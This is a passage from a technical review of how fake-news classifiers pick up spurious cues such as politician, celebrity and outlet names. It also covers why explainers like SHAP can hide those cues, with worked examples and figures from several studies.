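Here *x*ₜ is the embedding of the word at position *t*, *u*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the numbers learned for filter *i* in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The score for fake is the weighted sum of the 128 responses, Σ*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ. The score for real is a similar sum with its own weights, and a last step converts the two scores into probabilities.

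Because the scores are simple sums, the researchers could trace a verdict back to the words behind it. They calculated *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ for every filter and picked the 20 filters that contributed most. For each of these, they found which of the 998 positions had produced the maximum and read the three words there. Unlike LIME and SHAP, this method takes only one pass through the network.

However, the trace counts only the triplet with the highest response for each filter. Suppose that a filter has a weight of 1 for fake, and that it responds with 3.0 to "Donald J Trump" and with 2.8 to "Hillary Clinton emails" in the same article. The trace assigns 3.0 to the Trump phrase and nothing to the Clinton phrase. But deleting the Trump phrase lowers the score by only 0.2, because the Clinton phrase then becomes the maximum. The Shapley values are 1.6 and 1.4, which better describe two phrases that can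 substitute for each other. O'Brien acknowledged that the trace does not show whether deleting a phrase would change the verdict, and built a web application in which users could edit an article and see how the probabilities changed.

An edit of this kind exposed a spurious cue in *Guardian* articles, which ended with a row of sharing buttons, the last of which read "Reuse this content". The dictionary filter had reduced this row to "on on on on on this content", and many of the network's filters had learned to detect it. The network confidently classified one *Guardian* article as real, but confidently classified it as fake when the words "this content" were removed. O'Brien removed the phrase from the whole dataset and retrained the network, which then classified the article correctly using other phrases. Accuracy fell slightly, as expected after removing such an easy cue.

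The traces also showed that "Donald J Trump" was a decisive triplet. O'Brien wanted the classifier to ignore names, and the dictionary filter was partly meant to remove them, but it left many in place. The words that most often triggered the final model's filters include "England", "Wales", "Oxford" and "trump". The word "trump" presumably stayed in because it is also an ordinary English word.

### The result and its two readings

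For the main test, the researchers set aside all 4,416 articles containing "Trump" and trained the network on the rest. Across five training runs from different random starting values, accuracy on the Trump articles averaged 87.7%, with a spread of 0.9 points. For comparison, the network trained in the usual way averaged 93.5% on 4,000 randomly chosen articles, with a spread of 0.2 points.

O'Brien and colleagues interpret the 5.8-point accuracy gap as overfitting to topics. The error rate nearly doubles, from 6.5% to 12.3%. Accuracy also fell in the thesis's repeat experiments, which separately excluded "election", "war" and "email", so the effect is not limited to one politician.

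They also stressed how much accuracy the classifier kept. A classifier that relied only on the word "Trump" would have had no cue to use here, but this one still classified seven out of eight articles correctly. It must therefore have used cues that also appear in articles about other subjects, though this result doesn't show whether those cues had anything to do with falsehood.

### What else differed between the two tests

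Some of the 5.8-point gap may reflect how hard political articles are to classify, and if so, the gap overstates the overfitting. The 93.5% comes from articles on all subjects, including football and film, while the 87.7% comes only from articles that mention Trump, which may be harder even for a network that has trained on many of them. Error counts in the thesis suggest that political articles are harder. When the network had trained on all topics, it made no errors on the dataset's 669 football articles from the *Guardian*, 11 on the 625 US news articles from the same paper, and 19 on the 186 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*.

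The mix of classes changed as well. The thesis, which used a larger version of the dataset, counted "Trump" in 1,926 real and 3,664 fake articles. Scaled to the published test, this means that roughly 60% of the Trump articles were fake, compared with roughly 40% of the articles left for training. A classifier's logit includes the odds of the two classes in its training data. If the classifier weighed all the evidence correctly but kept the old odds, its logit would be too low by

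$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}-\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.81$$

The classifier would then misclassify any Trump article to which it gave a probability of being fake between 0.31 and 0.5, even though its language processing had not failed.

Removing the Trump articles left 11,984 for training. If the 4,000 random test articles came out of the same 16,400, the other network had 12,400, only 3% more, so the loss of training data was small overall. However, the missing articles were mostly political, so the network lost a larger share of its political examples.

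These three differences could all have made the gap too large. The other election names in training would have had the opposite effect. Only articles with the word "Trump" were left out, so the network could still learn from articles about Hillary Clinton or WikiLeaks, and the researchers note that both names appeared more in the fake articles. Embeddings place similar words close together, so a filter that has learned to respond to one candidate's name will tend to respond to the other's. The dictionary filter may have removed some of these names, but campaign words such as "nominee" and "presidential" stayed in. A network that had learned to label articles about election politics as fake would have done quite well on the Trump articles, since most of them were fake, and its score would have been mistaken for generalisation.

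A cleaner experiment would keep the test articles fixed. The researchers could have put half of the Trump articles in the test set, then trained one network with the other half and one without it, keeping the number of training articles and the class mix the same. The difference between the two networks' scores would have measured the effect of never having seen the topic. For a stricter test, the researchers could have removed everything about the election.

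### Two newspapers on both sides of the split

Even that experiment would not solve the most serious problem, which is that the test articles came from the same sources as the training articles. The real articles in both sets came from the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, and the fake ones came from the same 244 sites. A network that had only learned to recognise the two newspapers would have passed the test. MIT News' *Peering under the hood of fake-news detectors* quotes Preslav Nakov, a computer scientist at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, who praised the test on an unseen topic but asked how anyone could be sure that the system had not just learned the writing style of two outlets.

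The traced words partly support this suspicion. O'Brien and colleagues saw a tendency to exaggerate in the fake articles, and some of the words listed in the thesis fit that pattern. It associates "totally", "completely" and "millions" with fake news, and "partly", "slightly" and "six" with real news. The paper's random sample of words from the Trump articles fits less well. Its adjectives for real news include "chaotic", "fierce", "radical" and "worst", while those for fake news include "moderate", "standard" and "bipartisan". Other words point to particular publishers. One filter in the final model responded to "England", "Wales", "Oxford" and "MP", as a detector of British news would. Among the words for fake news, "donate", "reserved" and "herein" look like remnants of appeals and legal notices at the foot of web pages.

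Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, ran a similar experiment on ISOT, where every real article comes from Reuters. Verma trained classifiers on one set of subject headings and tested them on the others, with Reuters' political news in training and its world news in the test. The F1 of the best simple word-based classifier fell from 0.99 on the ordinary test to 0.81 on the new subjects. Much of the drop came from the class mix, since 46% of the articles in the ordinary test were fake but only 12% of those in the new-subject test were. When Verma resampled the new-subject test so that 46% of its articles were fake, F1 was 0.94.

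Verma puts the genuine loss at 5.2 points of average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones. Average precision needs no cut-off between fake and real, but it also falls when fake articles become rarer, so 5.2 points probably overstates the loss. The resampled F1 avoids this problem and still shows a loss of almost five points. A similar correction to the Trump experiment would have shown how much of its gap was due to topic.

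DistilBERT, a larger network, did worse on the new subjects. Its F1 was 0.999 on the ordinary test, but it labelled almost everything on unfamiliar subjects fake, and its F1 there was 0.69 even with the class mix restored. The validation set was drawn from the familiar subjects, so the score of 0.9995 on it did not reveal the problem. Verma then took three classifiers trained on ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of short political statements that PolitiFact had checked. All three performed close to chance, and labelling every statement real would have been more accurate. LIAR's statements average 18 words and ISOT's articles about 415, so length may explain part of the failure. Still, the word-based classifier had kept most of its accuracy on new subjects and then did little better than guessing on LIAR, so passing a held-out-topic test is weak evidence that a classifier can recognise falsehood.

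Deleting words does not solve this problem either. Verma removed the 1,000 words with the largest weights from a simple classifier, including "said", "video" and the names of weekdays, and F1 fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. A newspaper's style is spread over thousands of words, so it is harder to remove than a single phrase like "this content".

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) tested topics and outlets separately, using 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers. They grouped each year's articles into ten broad topics and held out the smallest, which made up about a fifth of the articles. MCC fell from 0.46 on familiar topics to 0.38 on the new ones. In another test they held out every article about COVID-19, and MCC did not drop (0.43 on familiar events and 0.46 on COVID-19). They suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about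 everything else. The COVID-19 result is reassuring about breaking news, but it is also consistent with a classifier that mainly recognises how publishers write.

Holding out publishers instead lowered MCC by about 0.1, and by about 0.5 when training included only the most prolific publisher of each type. Przybyla (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, likewise found that general-purpose text classifiers overfit to the sources in their training data. Two newspapers supplied all the real articles in O'Brien and colleagues' dataset, so it was much closer to the case with one publisher of each type than to the broader one. Testing their classifier on unfamiliar outlets might well have lowered its performance more than the test on Trump did.

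### Names that explainers found in later classifiers

A held-out test can show that accuracy falls on a topic, but not which words are responsible. Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Evaluating Fake News Detection Models from Explainable Machine Learning Perspectives*, looked for such words in three published classifiers, using 1,084 news items checked by PolitiFact. The most accurate, dEFEND (82%), reads both the article and the comments users posted about it. For this classifier, integrated gradients ranked "trump" first among the comment words and "fakenews" second. "Trump" was not among the top seven words from the articles, which included "content", "old" and "gallup".

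For HDSF, a classifier that analyses how an article's sentences fit together, "of", "2016" and "ohio" ranked highest. The third classifier, TCNN-URG, represents text in a form that the researchers could not trace back to single words. The researchers report the size of each word's contribution but not its direction, so it is unclear whether "trump" pushed dEFEND towards fake or real. Where the word appears still matters because, if someone repeated the Trump experiment on dEFEND and removed only the articles that mention Trump, his name would remain in the comments on other articles, and the classifier could still learn from it.

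Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, provide more detail for Brazilian news. They trained BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, separately on two datasets: Fake.Br, with news from 2016 to 2018, and FakeRecogna, with news from 2019 to 2021. On held-out texts from the same dataset, the Fake.Br model was 99.1% accurate and the FakeRecogna model was 99.5% accurate. They also trained a version on each dataset after removing numbers and common function words such as "the" and "of", and accuracy fell to about 96%. They then produced 312 explanations with LIME and integrated gradients and studied 32 of them closely.

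Politicians' names pushed some predictions towards real and others towards fake. In a false article that the FakeRecogna classifier labelled real, "Bolsonaro", the name of the president at the time, pushed towards real according to both explainers. "Crivella", another politician's name, did the same in a true article, according to LIME. In a true article that the Fake.Br classifier labelled fake, the words that pushed towards fake in LIME's explanation included "Cid", also a politician's name, the abbreviation for the Supreme Court, and the insult "picareta" (crook). The researchers report that political words mostly counted towards real in the FakeRecogna classifiers and towards fake in the Fake.Br ones, and suggest that a change of government between the periods the datasets cover may be responsible. People's names are also more frequent in the fake articles in Fake.Br and in the real articles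 in FakeRecogna, so the classifiers may have learned to associate names in general with one label, without learning much about any particular politician.

Many of the other highlighted words had nothing to do with politics. The Portuguese words for "the" and "of" came up repeatedly, and so did "said" and "according to". The explainers sometimes contradicted each other. In one article, the name of the fact-checking agency Lupa pushed the classifier's prediction towards real according to LIME and towards fake according to integrated gradients.

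To see which explainer was more trustworthy, the researchers deleted the top-ranked words one by one, up to five per text, and recorded the classifiers' average confidence. Confidence barely changed in most cases. For the Fake.Br classifier with function words, deleting LIME's top five words lowered it only from 0.968 to 0.960. The exception was LIME on the FakeRecogna classifier with function words, where average confidence was still 0.97 after three deletions but fell to 0.50 after the fourth. The researchers interpret this as a sign that LIME's explanations were more accurate there. But it is odd that the fourth word mattered so much more than the first three, and the result needs to be replicated because this group had only 37 texts. The small effects elsewhere suggest that the classifiers relied on many words. If so, deleting "Bolsonaro" from the training data would do little to fix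 them.

All four classifiers lost at least 16 points of accuracy when the researchers changed the test data, and several ended up near 50%. The Fake.Br classifier without function words, for example, fell from 96% to 52% when only the dataset changed. Political words that point in opposite directions could have contributed to these drops, but they can't fully explain them, because three of the classifiers also fell to about 50% when the researchers changed only whether the test texts contained function words. That fits the prominence of "the" and "of" in the explanations.

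Vicentini and colleagues measured accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset but did not compare explanations there, so it is unknown whether "Bolsonaro" still pushed the classifier towards predicting "real" in the older articles. Swapping the name for another politician's in articles from both datasets could settle this with little effort.

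## Celebrity and outlet names in two news datasets

Classifiers also learn to rely on the names of celebrities and news outlets. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) found that celebrity names were a cue in FakeNewsNet, a widely used dataset of mostly entertainment news. They trained a bag-of-words model on the headlines and read its weights without an explainer. The five words that counted most towards "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifier", presumably Jennifer. The five that counted most towards "reliable" were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards". Ranking words by how much more often they occur with one label than chance would predict gave nearly the same lists.

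This simple model classified about 78% of the articles correctly. A BERT-based model that read the articles as well as the headlines reached only 81%. Zhou and colleagues treat it as a warning sign that the simple model's strongest words make no sense as evidence of unreliability, yet a far more powerful model hardly does better.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the word lists. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) reports 17,441 real and 5,755 fake articles, so a program that always answered "real" would be right 75% of the time. If Zhou and colleagues kept those proportions, the bag-of-words model was about three percentage points more accurate than that program, and the BERT model about six. The gap between the two models would then be small partly because neither had learned very much. Most headlines don't mention Brad Pitt, so even a strong reliance on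 his name changes few classifications.

### How the celebrities got into the fake class

About 95% of FakeNewsNet's articles belong to its entertainment part. Shu and colleagues took the fake stories there from GossipCop, a website that rated celebrity rumours from 0 (fake) to 10 (real), and kept those that scored below 5. GossipCop existed mainly to expose false stories, and almost 90% of those it rated scored below 5, so they collected the real stories from a single outlet, E! Online, and treated everything it published as true.

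GossipCop mostly checked rumours about very famous people, because those are the rumours that spread. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the unreliable articles had clickbait headlines naming celebrities, while the reliable ones named fewer celebrities and used a wider range of words. E! Online also reports on television seasons and awards ceremonies, which probably explains two of the words associated with reliable articles. In this dataset, "Brad Pitt" in a headline roughly means that GossipCop thought the story worth checking. A classifier that treats his name as a sign of unreliability would therefore penalise even an accurate report that he had won an award.

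The way Shu and colleagues retrieved the fake stories probably strengthened the link between celebrity names and the fake label. GossipCop did not provide the addresses of the articles it checked, so they used software to turn GossipCop's headlines into Google searches. The software reduced "Jennifer Aniston, Brad Pitt NOT 'Just Married' Despite Report" to the names and the quoted phrase, and searched for "Jennifer Aniston Brad Pitt Just Married". A search for two names tends to find pages with those names in the headline. They did not use this step for the E! Online articles.

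Searching also brought in some wrong articles. Zhou and colleagues cite a story about celebrities' reactions to a truck attack in New York. It quotes the celebrities' tweets and looks accurate, but the dataset labels it unreliable. The researchers suspect the search returned a different article from the one GossipCop had rated.

### Screening datasets by their most frequent words

Zhou and colleagues recommend that dataset builders train a bag-of-words model on their data, look at its strongest words, and compare its accuracy with that of a leading model. They tried this on Fakeddit, a collection of over a million Reddit posts that labels each post by the forum it came from. Their bag-of-words model was right on 86.9% of the posts, slightly more than the 86.4% reported for BERT-based models. Its strongest words included "psbattle", which marks entries in a photo-editing contest, and "mrw"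 ("my reaction when"), both of which identify types of forum.

In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) automated a similar check and ran it on dozens of datasets. They took the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, excluding common function words, and trained a random forest to predict the labels from those words alone. A random forest combines the predictions of a set of decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the words. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the true and false classes, on a scale from 0 to 100. Random guessing in the proportions of the labels scores about 50. A score well above 50 means that a classifier could do well on the dataset without considering what any text claims.

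Thibault and colleagues flagged twelve datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Score from 40 words | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | COVID-19 claims | 60.9 | 50.2 |
| IFND | Indian news | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| MM-COVID | COVID-19 claims in several languages | 77.1 | 51.2 |
| TruthSeeker2023 | tweets | 66.8 | 50.0 |
| Twitter15 | rumours on Twitter | 62.2 | 48.9 |
| Twitter16 | rumours on Twitter | 66.4 | 43.3 |
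| BanFakeNews | articles in Bangla | 91.8 | about 50 |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | 296 political articles | 72.2 | about 50 |
| Celebrity | 500 articles about celebrities | 64.0 | about 50 |
| CT-FAN | articles from fact-checking sites | 62.2 | about 50 |
| ISOT | Reuters articles and fake news | 91.8 | about 50 |
| TI-CNN | news articles | 89.1 | about 50 |

Some of the spurious cues in TruthSeeker2023 are names. Of its 10,664 tweets containing "Biden", 10,620 are labelled false, as are all 2,584 containing "Harris". Tweets containing "Trump" are more mixed, with 3,651 of 9,880 labelled false. By the same arithmetic as in the 5G example, a bag-of-words model that used only the word "Biden" would give it a weight of ln(10,620/44), or about 5.5 logits, which corresponds to a probability of over 99% that a tweet containing it is false. In IFND, "fact" appears in 9,384 texts, all but 17 of them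 labelled false, probably because many of those texts came from fact-checkers' headlines.

The words in Twitter16 are much rarer. "Steve" occurs 15 times, always in false posts, and "potus" 11 times, always in true ones. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) offers an explanation for patterns like these. The posts in Twitter15 and Twitter16 were collected by event, and many nearly identical posts about one event were given the same label, so any name connected with the event predicts the label. The posting date also predicts it. Thibault and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 95.9 on Twitter16 using only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which depend on when it was posted.

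A dataset that passes the keyword check may still contain spurious cues. Wu and Hooi found the same kinds of problem in PHEME, another collection of Twitter rumours, which is not among the twelve. The check covers only 40 words, so it can miss hundreds of names that are each too rare to make the list. It can also underrate a cue in a lopsided dataset. In CoAID, for example, about 93% of the claims are true, and a forest that rarely predicts "false" gets a low macro-F1 even if its few "false" predictions are right. The scores for the two smallest datasets are uncertain because a few hundred articles can produce a high or low score by luck.

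### NELA: recognising the outlet

FakeNewsNet labels each story separately. NELA-GT, a series of large news collections with an edition for each year from 2018, gives every article the label of its outlet. The *Daily Mail* has a low rating for factual reporting, so its accurate report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen counts as unreliable, while very similar reports from highly rated outlets count as reliable.

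Under this scheme, anything that identifies the outlet also reveals the label. Training therefore rewards a classifier for recognising outlets, but such a classifier is of little practical use. Zhou and colleagues point out that a platform can handle known outlets with a list, but needs a classifier for outlets that nobody has rated yet.

To test for that situation, they made a source-disjoint split, in which no outlet appears in both the training and test texts. They randomly assigned each outlet, with all its articles, to training, validation or testing. They repeated this five times with articles from the 2018 edition, using equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles so that guessing would give 50% accuracy.

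In another experiment they kept the ordinary random split but shuffled the labels among the outlets. An outlet's label no longer had anything to do with its reliability, so a classifier could score well only by learning which outlet had which arbitrary label. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over the five source-disjoint splits in brackets:

| Classifier and input | Random split | Random split, shuffled labels | Source-disjoint split |
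|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, headlines | 77.5 | 66.3 | 67.2 (4.1) |
| RoBERTa, headlines | 85.2 | 74.4 | 70.4 (4.3) |
| RoBERTa, headlines and articles | 96.9 | 95.0 | 80.4 (11.9) |

With access to the full articles, RoBERTa learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 96.9% on the random split is no evidence that it learned anything about reliability. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models bypass the real task and just memorise the outlets, but the shuffled labels show only that RoBERTa *can* do this. Its 80.4% on unfamiliar outlets is well above 50%, so it must have learned something that unreliable outlets have in common, such as their subjects, tone or politics. The logistic regression also suggests this, because it scored 11 points higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

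The 80.4% average is also uncertain by about five points in either direction, because RoBERTa scored above 90% on the best of the five splits and below 60% on the worst. A study that reports a single source-disjoint split could easily get a misleadingly high or low score.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a new outlet is easy to classify when it resembles a training outlet with the same label. For each test outlet, they divided the distance to the nearest training outlet with the opposite label by the distance to the nearest one with the same label. This ratio averaged 11.6 for the ten outlets that RoBERTa classified best and 5.8 for the ten it classified worst, and three other measures of distance gave the same pattern. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is partly circular because they calculated the distances from RoBERTa's own internal representation of the articles, which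 its last layer also uses to choose a label. RoBERTa will therefore usually classify an outlet as reliable if it places that outlet close to reliable ones.

They found no comparable effect of time. Models trained on 2018 articles showed no clear decline over the twelve months of 2019, although they caution that a larger event such as COVID-19 might have changed that. Sports headlines were common among the correct predictions, and political headlines were common among the wrong ones.

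Source-disjoint splits have since become more common. *TRACE* (2025), which presents a system for scoring the reliability of web pages, puts 80% of its sources in training, 10% in validation and 10% in testing. It states that this ensures the model learns from content rather than from the source. The split cannot ensure this, because it determines only what the test measures. The training articles still contain each outlet's habits, and the model can still learn them.

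### Eight names missing from SHAP's ranking

NELA's strong source cue makes it a good dataset for testing an explainer. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022) used the 2019 edition, which covers 260 outlets. They excluded outlets with mixed ratings and trained a logistic regression and DistilBERT on 10,000 articles for each type of split. On the random split, the logistic regression classified 83.8% of test articles correctly and DistilBERT 91.3%. On the source-disjoint split, they scored 74.5% and 75.4%.

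DistilBERT's advantage had almost disappeared, and Bašić and colleagues suggest that simple, readable models deserve more attention. But they used only one source-disjoint split, and Zhou and colleagues' results varied by far more than a point between splits. DistilBERT correctly classified 85% of articles from unfamiliar reliable outlets but only 65% of those from unfamiliar unreliable ones.

Bašić and colleagues then applied SHAP to the logistic regression. This is a sensible way to test an explainer, because its attributions can be compared with the model's weights. The model had 30,000 features, each a single word or a phrase of two or three words. They ranked the features by the size of their weights, then ranked them again by their average absolute SHAP attribution across every article in the dataset.

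The two top-50 lists shared only 18 features. Eight outlet names were in the top 50 by weight but not in SHAP's: "ap" (7th by weight), "natural news" (9th), "cnsnews" (23rd), "cnsnews com" (24th), "breitbart" (30th), "msnbc" (41st), "cnn" (43rd) and "rt" (46th). "Tass", the name of a Russian news agency, was in both lists, but ranked 3rd by weight and 30th in SHAP's. SHAP's list instead had many function words, such as "in", "it" and "was". It also included "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight.

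Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP does not identify the source bias in the model and might not be suitable for text. They add that some words were the top contributor to "reliable" in one article and to "unreliable" in another, which they call "impossible". Simple arithmetic shows that both results are to be expected when SHAP is applied to a model of this kind.

### Why the average hides a rare name

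For a linear model, SHAP has a simple formula. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives it as

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

Here *β*ᵢ is the weight of word *i*, *x*ᵢ is the word's value in the article, and *μ*ᵢ is its average value over the dataset. The formula holds if the words occur independently, or if SHAP fills in missing words with values drawn from other articles regardless of which words remain.

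The average *μ*ᵢ appears because SHAP compares the article with an average article. The earlier example compared the 5G post with an empty text, so only words in the post could have an attribution. Here an absent word also gets an attribution, because its absence makes the article differ from the average.

Suppose that a word's value is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not, and that it occurs in a share *p* of the articles. Its attribution is *β*(1 − *p*) in the articles that contain it and −*βp* in the rest. The average absolute attribution over all articles is then

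$$p\,|\beta|(1-p)+(1-p)\,|\beta|\,p=2p(1-p)\,|\beta|$$

This is the weight multiplied by a factor that depends only on how common the word is. The factor is 0.5 for a word in half of the articles and about 0.02 for a word in one article out of a hundred. Four invented words show the effect, with positive numbers pushing towards "unreliable":

| Word | Share of articles | Weight | Attribution if present | Attribution if absent | Average size, all articles | Average size, articles with the word |
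|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small outlet's name | 1% | 6 | 5.94 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 5.94 |
| Large outlet's name | 5% | 6 | 5.70 | −0.30 | 0.57 | 5.70 |
| "it" | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "said" | 60% | −0.8 | −0.32 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

The small outlet's name has 12 times the weight of "it" and practically determines the classification of any article containing the name. Averaged over all articles, the name still ranks below "it" because it contributes almost nothing in 99 out of 100. With these weights, a name has to occur in just over 2% of articles to rank above "it". NELA's 2019 edition has 260 outlets, so most of their names are probably rarer than that. The large outlet's name is common enough to rank first. "Tass" may have stayed in SHAP's list for the same reason, if it occurs in more articles than the other names do.

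The actual model used TF-IDF values instead of 0 and 1. TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word occurs in an article by a factor that is larger for rarer words, then scales the results so that long and short articles are comparable. With the usual formula and 10,000 articles, the factor is 5.6 for a word found in 100 of them and 1 for a word found in all of them. But an article may contain an outlet's name once and "the" 25 times, so "the" can still have the larger value. A word's average absolute attribution equals the size of its weight times the average distance of its value from the mean for that word. "The" occurs in nearly every article, but more often in some than in others, so its value varies a good deal across the dataset. That can bring it into SHAP's top 50 despite a tiny weight.

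TF-IDF also explains why the sign changes. Suppose that "the" has a weight of 1 and an average value of 0.4. In an article where its value is 0.5, its attribution is 1 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.1, towards "unreliable". In another article, where its value is 0.3, the attribution is −0.1, towards "reliable", because that article uses the word less than the average article does. With a fixed weight, using a word more always pushes the prediction in the same direction, but the word's attribution can still be positive in one article and negative in another.

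Overlapping features complicate this slightly, because "cnsnews" and "cnsnews com" nearly always occur together and so are far from independent. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP using the model's expected output given the words known to be present. Under that definition, a word can be given some of the credit for others that usually accompany it. This could move names up or down a little, but it is unlikely to raise them much, since most articles would still contain neither feature.

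### Which averages bring the names back

The simplest remedy is to average over only the articles that contain the word. The two outlet names in the table above then score 5.94 and 5.70, and neither common word scores above 0.32. For a rare word whose value is 0 or 1, this average almost equals the size of its weight, so the ranking comes close to the one that Bašić and colleagues used as their standard. This averaging needs no further runs of the explainer, because the attributions for each article already exist.

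With this average, a word that occurs in only two or three articles can get a large weight by accident, and such words could fill a list of 50. Requiring a word to occur in at least, say, 20 articles would remove most of them. A developer who knows which outlet published each article can also average the attributions separately for each outlet. An outlet's name will then be near the top of that outlet's list if it appears in most of its articles, even if the outlet is small.

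Adding up the attributions of related words can reveal an influence that a ranking of single words misses. Suppose 50 outlet names each appear in a different 1% of the articles, 25 of them with a weight of 6 and 25 with a weight of −6. Each name's attribution has an average size of 0.12 over all articles, well below those of "it" and "said". When the attributions of all 50 names are added up within each article, an article that contains one of the names gets a total of 6 or −6, and an article that contains none gets 0, because the small attributions for absent names cancel out. Half of the articles contain a name, so the average size of the total is 3, about eight times that of "said". Together, the outlet names would be by far the largest influence on the classifier's verdicts.

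To do this, a developer has to suspect that outlet names are spurious cues and have a list of them. The NELA dataset comes with such a list. Software that recognises named entities could supply one for celebrities or politicians.

The eight missing names are evidence against summarising SHAP attributions by averaging them over all texts, and Bašić and colleagues are right that this can mislead. Their warning matters in practice because the standard bar chart in SHAP's software uses the same average. But the attributions for single articles do show the names. An article that contains "natural news" should have that phrase at or near the top of its explanation.

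SHAP's ranking did include some source cues. The strongest feature shared by both lists was "apos", which looks like a remnant of the code that web pages use for an apostrophe, and both lists also included "read more". Neither has anything to do with reliability. Both probably mark outlets whose web pages left such fragments in the text, much as "this content" marked the *Guardian* in O'Brien's experiments. A developer who looked only at SHAP's list would still have had good reason to suspect that the model was recognising web pages.

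### What remains unexplained about DistilBERT

The formula for linear models does not apply to DistilBERT. Bašić and colleagues read several dozen of its SHAP explanations and again found many function words among the strongest features. In one article, 10 of the 20 strongest features were punctuation marks. In another, about a figure skating championship, "skating" pushed the prediction towards "unreliable" in the headline and towards "reliable" in the first sentence. The researchers doubt that the same word would have such different effects in two such similar places.

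Nobody can check SHAP's explanations against DistilBERT's true weights for "skating". They could be accurate, because a network can treat a headline differently from the text below it, and outlets have their own habits of punctuation. They could also be errors caused by SHAP testing the network on texts with words missing. Replacing "skating" with "dancing" in the headline alone, and then in the first sentence alone, would show whether the word's effect changes direction. Testing the explanations more broadly requires models in which researchers have planted a cue, so they know what the explainer should find.

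### Attempts at repair

Deleting outlet names appears to achieve little in ISOT. Verma found the word "Reuters" in 99.2% of the dataset's real articles and 0.04% of its fake ones, so the word alone almost separates the two classes. Verma removed it, along with the place names that open Reuters reports, the subject headings and 6,251 duplicate articles. F1 on a random split fell only from 0.994 to 0.981, because the agency's style remained.

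Zhou and colleagues instead changed the training, building a model that directly optimised the distances between outlets. They hoped it would handle unfamiliar outlets better, but in preliminary tests it did not improve significantly on the ordinary models.

Training on more outlets has worked better. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026), in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, trained BERT on FakeNewsNet and tested it on three datasets: FakeNewsNet itself, ISOT, and the data from a 2018 competition on the website Kaggle. They then added about 408,000 articles from NELA's 2019 edition, using the outlets' ratings as labels. They also trained a version on the NELA articles alone. The scores are macro-F1:

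| Training data | FakeNewsNet | Kaggle competition | ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsNet | 0.768 | 0.462 | 0.482 |
| FakeNewsNet and NELA | 0.756 | 0.665 | 0.940 |
| NELA | 0.600 | 0.671 | 0.961 |

The model trained only on FakeNewsNet was useless on the other two datasets, which contain mostly political news. Adding NELA to the training data raised its scores there by 20 and 46 points and lowered its FakeNewsNet score by about one. But a model trained on NELA alone scored slightly higher still on both political datasets. All of the improvement could therefore have come from NELA, and FakeNewsNet's celebrity stories added nothing that carried over to politics.

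The 0.961 on ISOT may overstate how well the model generalizes, because ISOT's real articles all come from Reuters. If Reuters is among NELA's reliable outlets, the model had already been trained on correctly labeled Reuters articles, and the test was not source-disjoint. The score on the competition data was much lower, at 0.671. Kishi and colleagues did not use an explainer on any of these models, so it is also unknown whether the extra articles weakened the reliance on names such as "Pitt" or only gave the model other cues for political news.

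The gain depended on the outlets' ratings. When Kishi and colleagues added the NELA articles without labels and trained the model to give stable answers under slight changes to its input, the score on FakeNewsNet rose to 0.785 but the score on ISOT fell to 0.461. They suggest this method can spread a dataset's biases to the new articles because it smooths decisions the model has already learned.

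Even with NELA's breadth, the model trained on the 2019 articles scored 0.787 on held-out articles from that year but 0.613 on the 2020 edition, which had about twice as many outlets. Some of that drop reflects a change in class mix, as in the Trump experiment, rather than unfamiliar outlets or new subjects. About 22% of the 2019 articles were unreliable, compared with 52% of those from 2020. Rebalancing the 2020 articles to the 2019 mix, as Verma did with ISOT, would separate this effect from the others. Testing the outlets that appear in both editions separately from the new ones would then show how much of the remaining drop comes from outlets the model had never seen.

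## Testing explainers with cues planted on purpose

Bašić and colleagues checked an explainer against the weights of a logistic regression. Nobody can do that with BERT's weights, but researchers can create a shortcut by inserting a made-up word into some training texts and making that word determine the label. The classifier will learn to rely on the word, so a good explainer should rank it first.

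Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a procedure for text classifiers. They used three datasets, none of them about misinformation. These were SST2 (sentences from film reviews, averaging 20 words), IMDB (whole film reviews, about ten times as long) and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic.

### Planting a token and checking that the model uses it

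To make each planted text, the researchers copied a random text from the dataset, inserted special tokens at random positions, and labeled the copy based only on those tokens. The tokens, #0 and #1, did not occur in the original texts. The planted texts made each dataset 20% larger.

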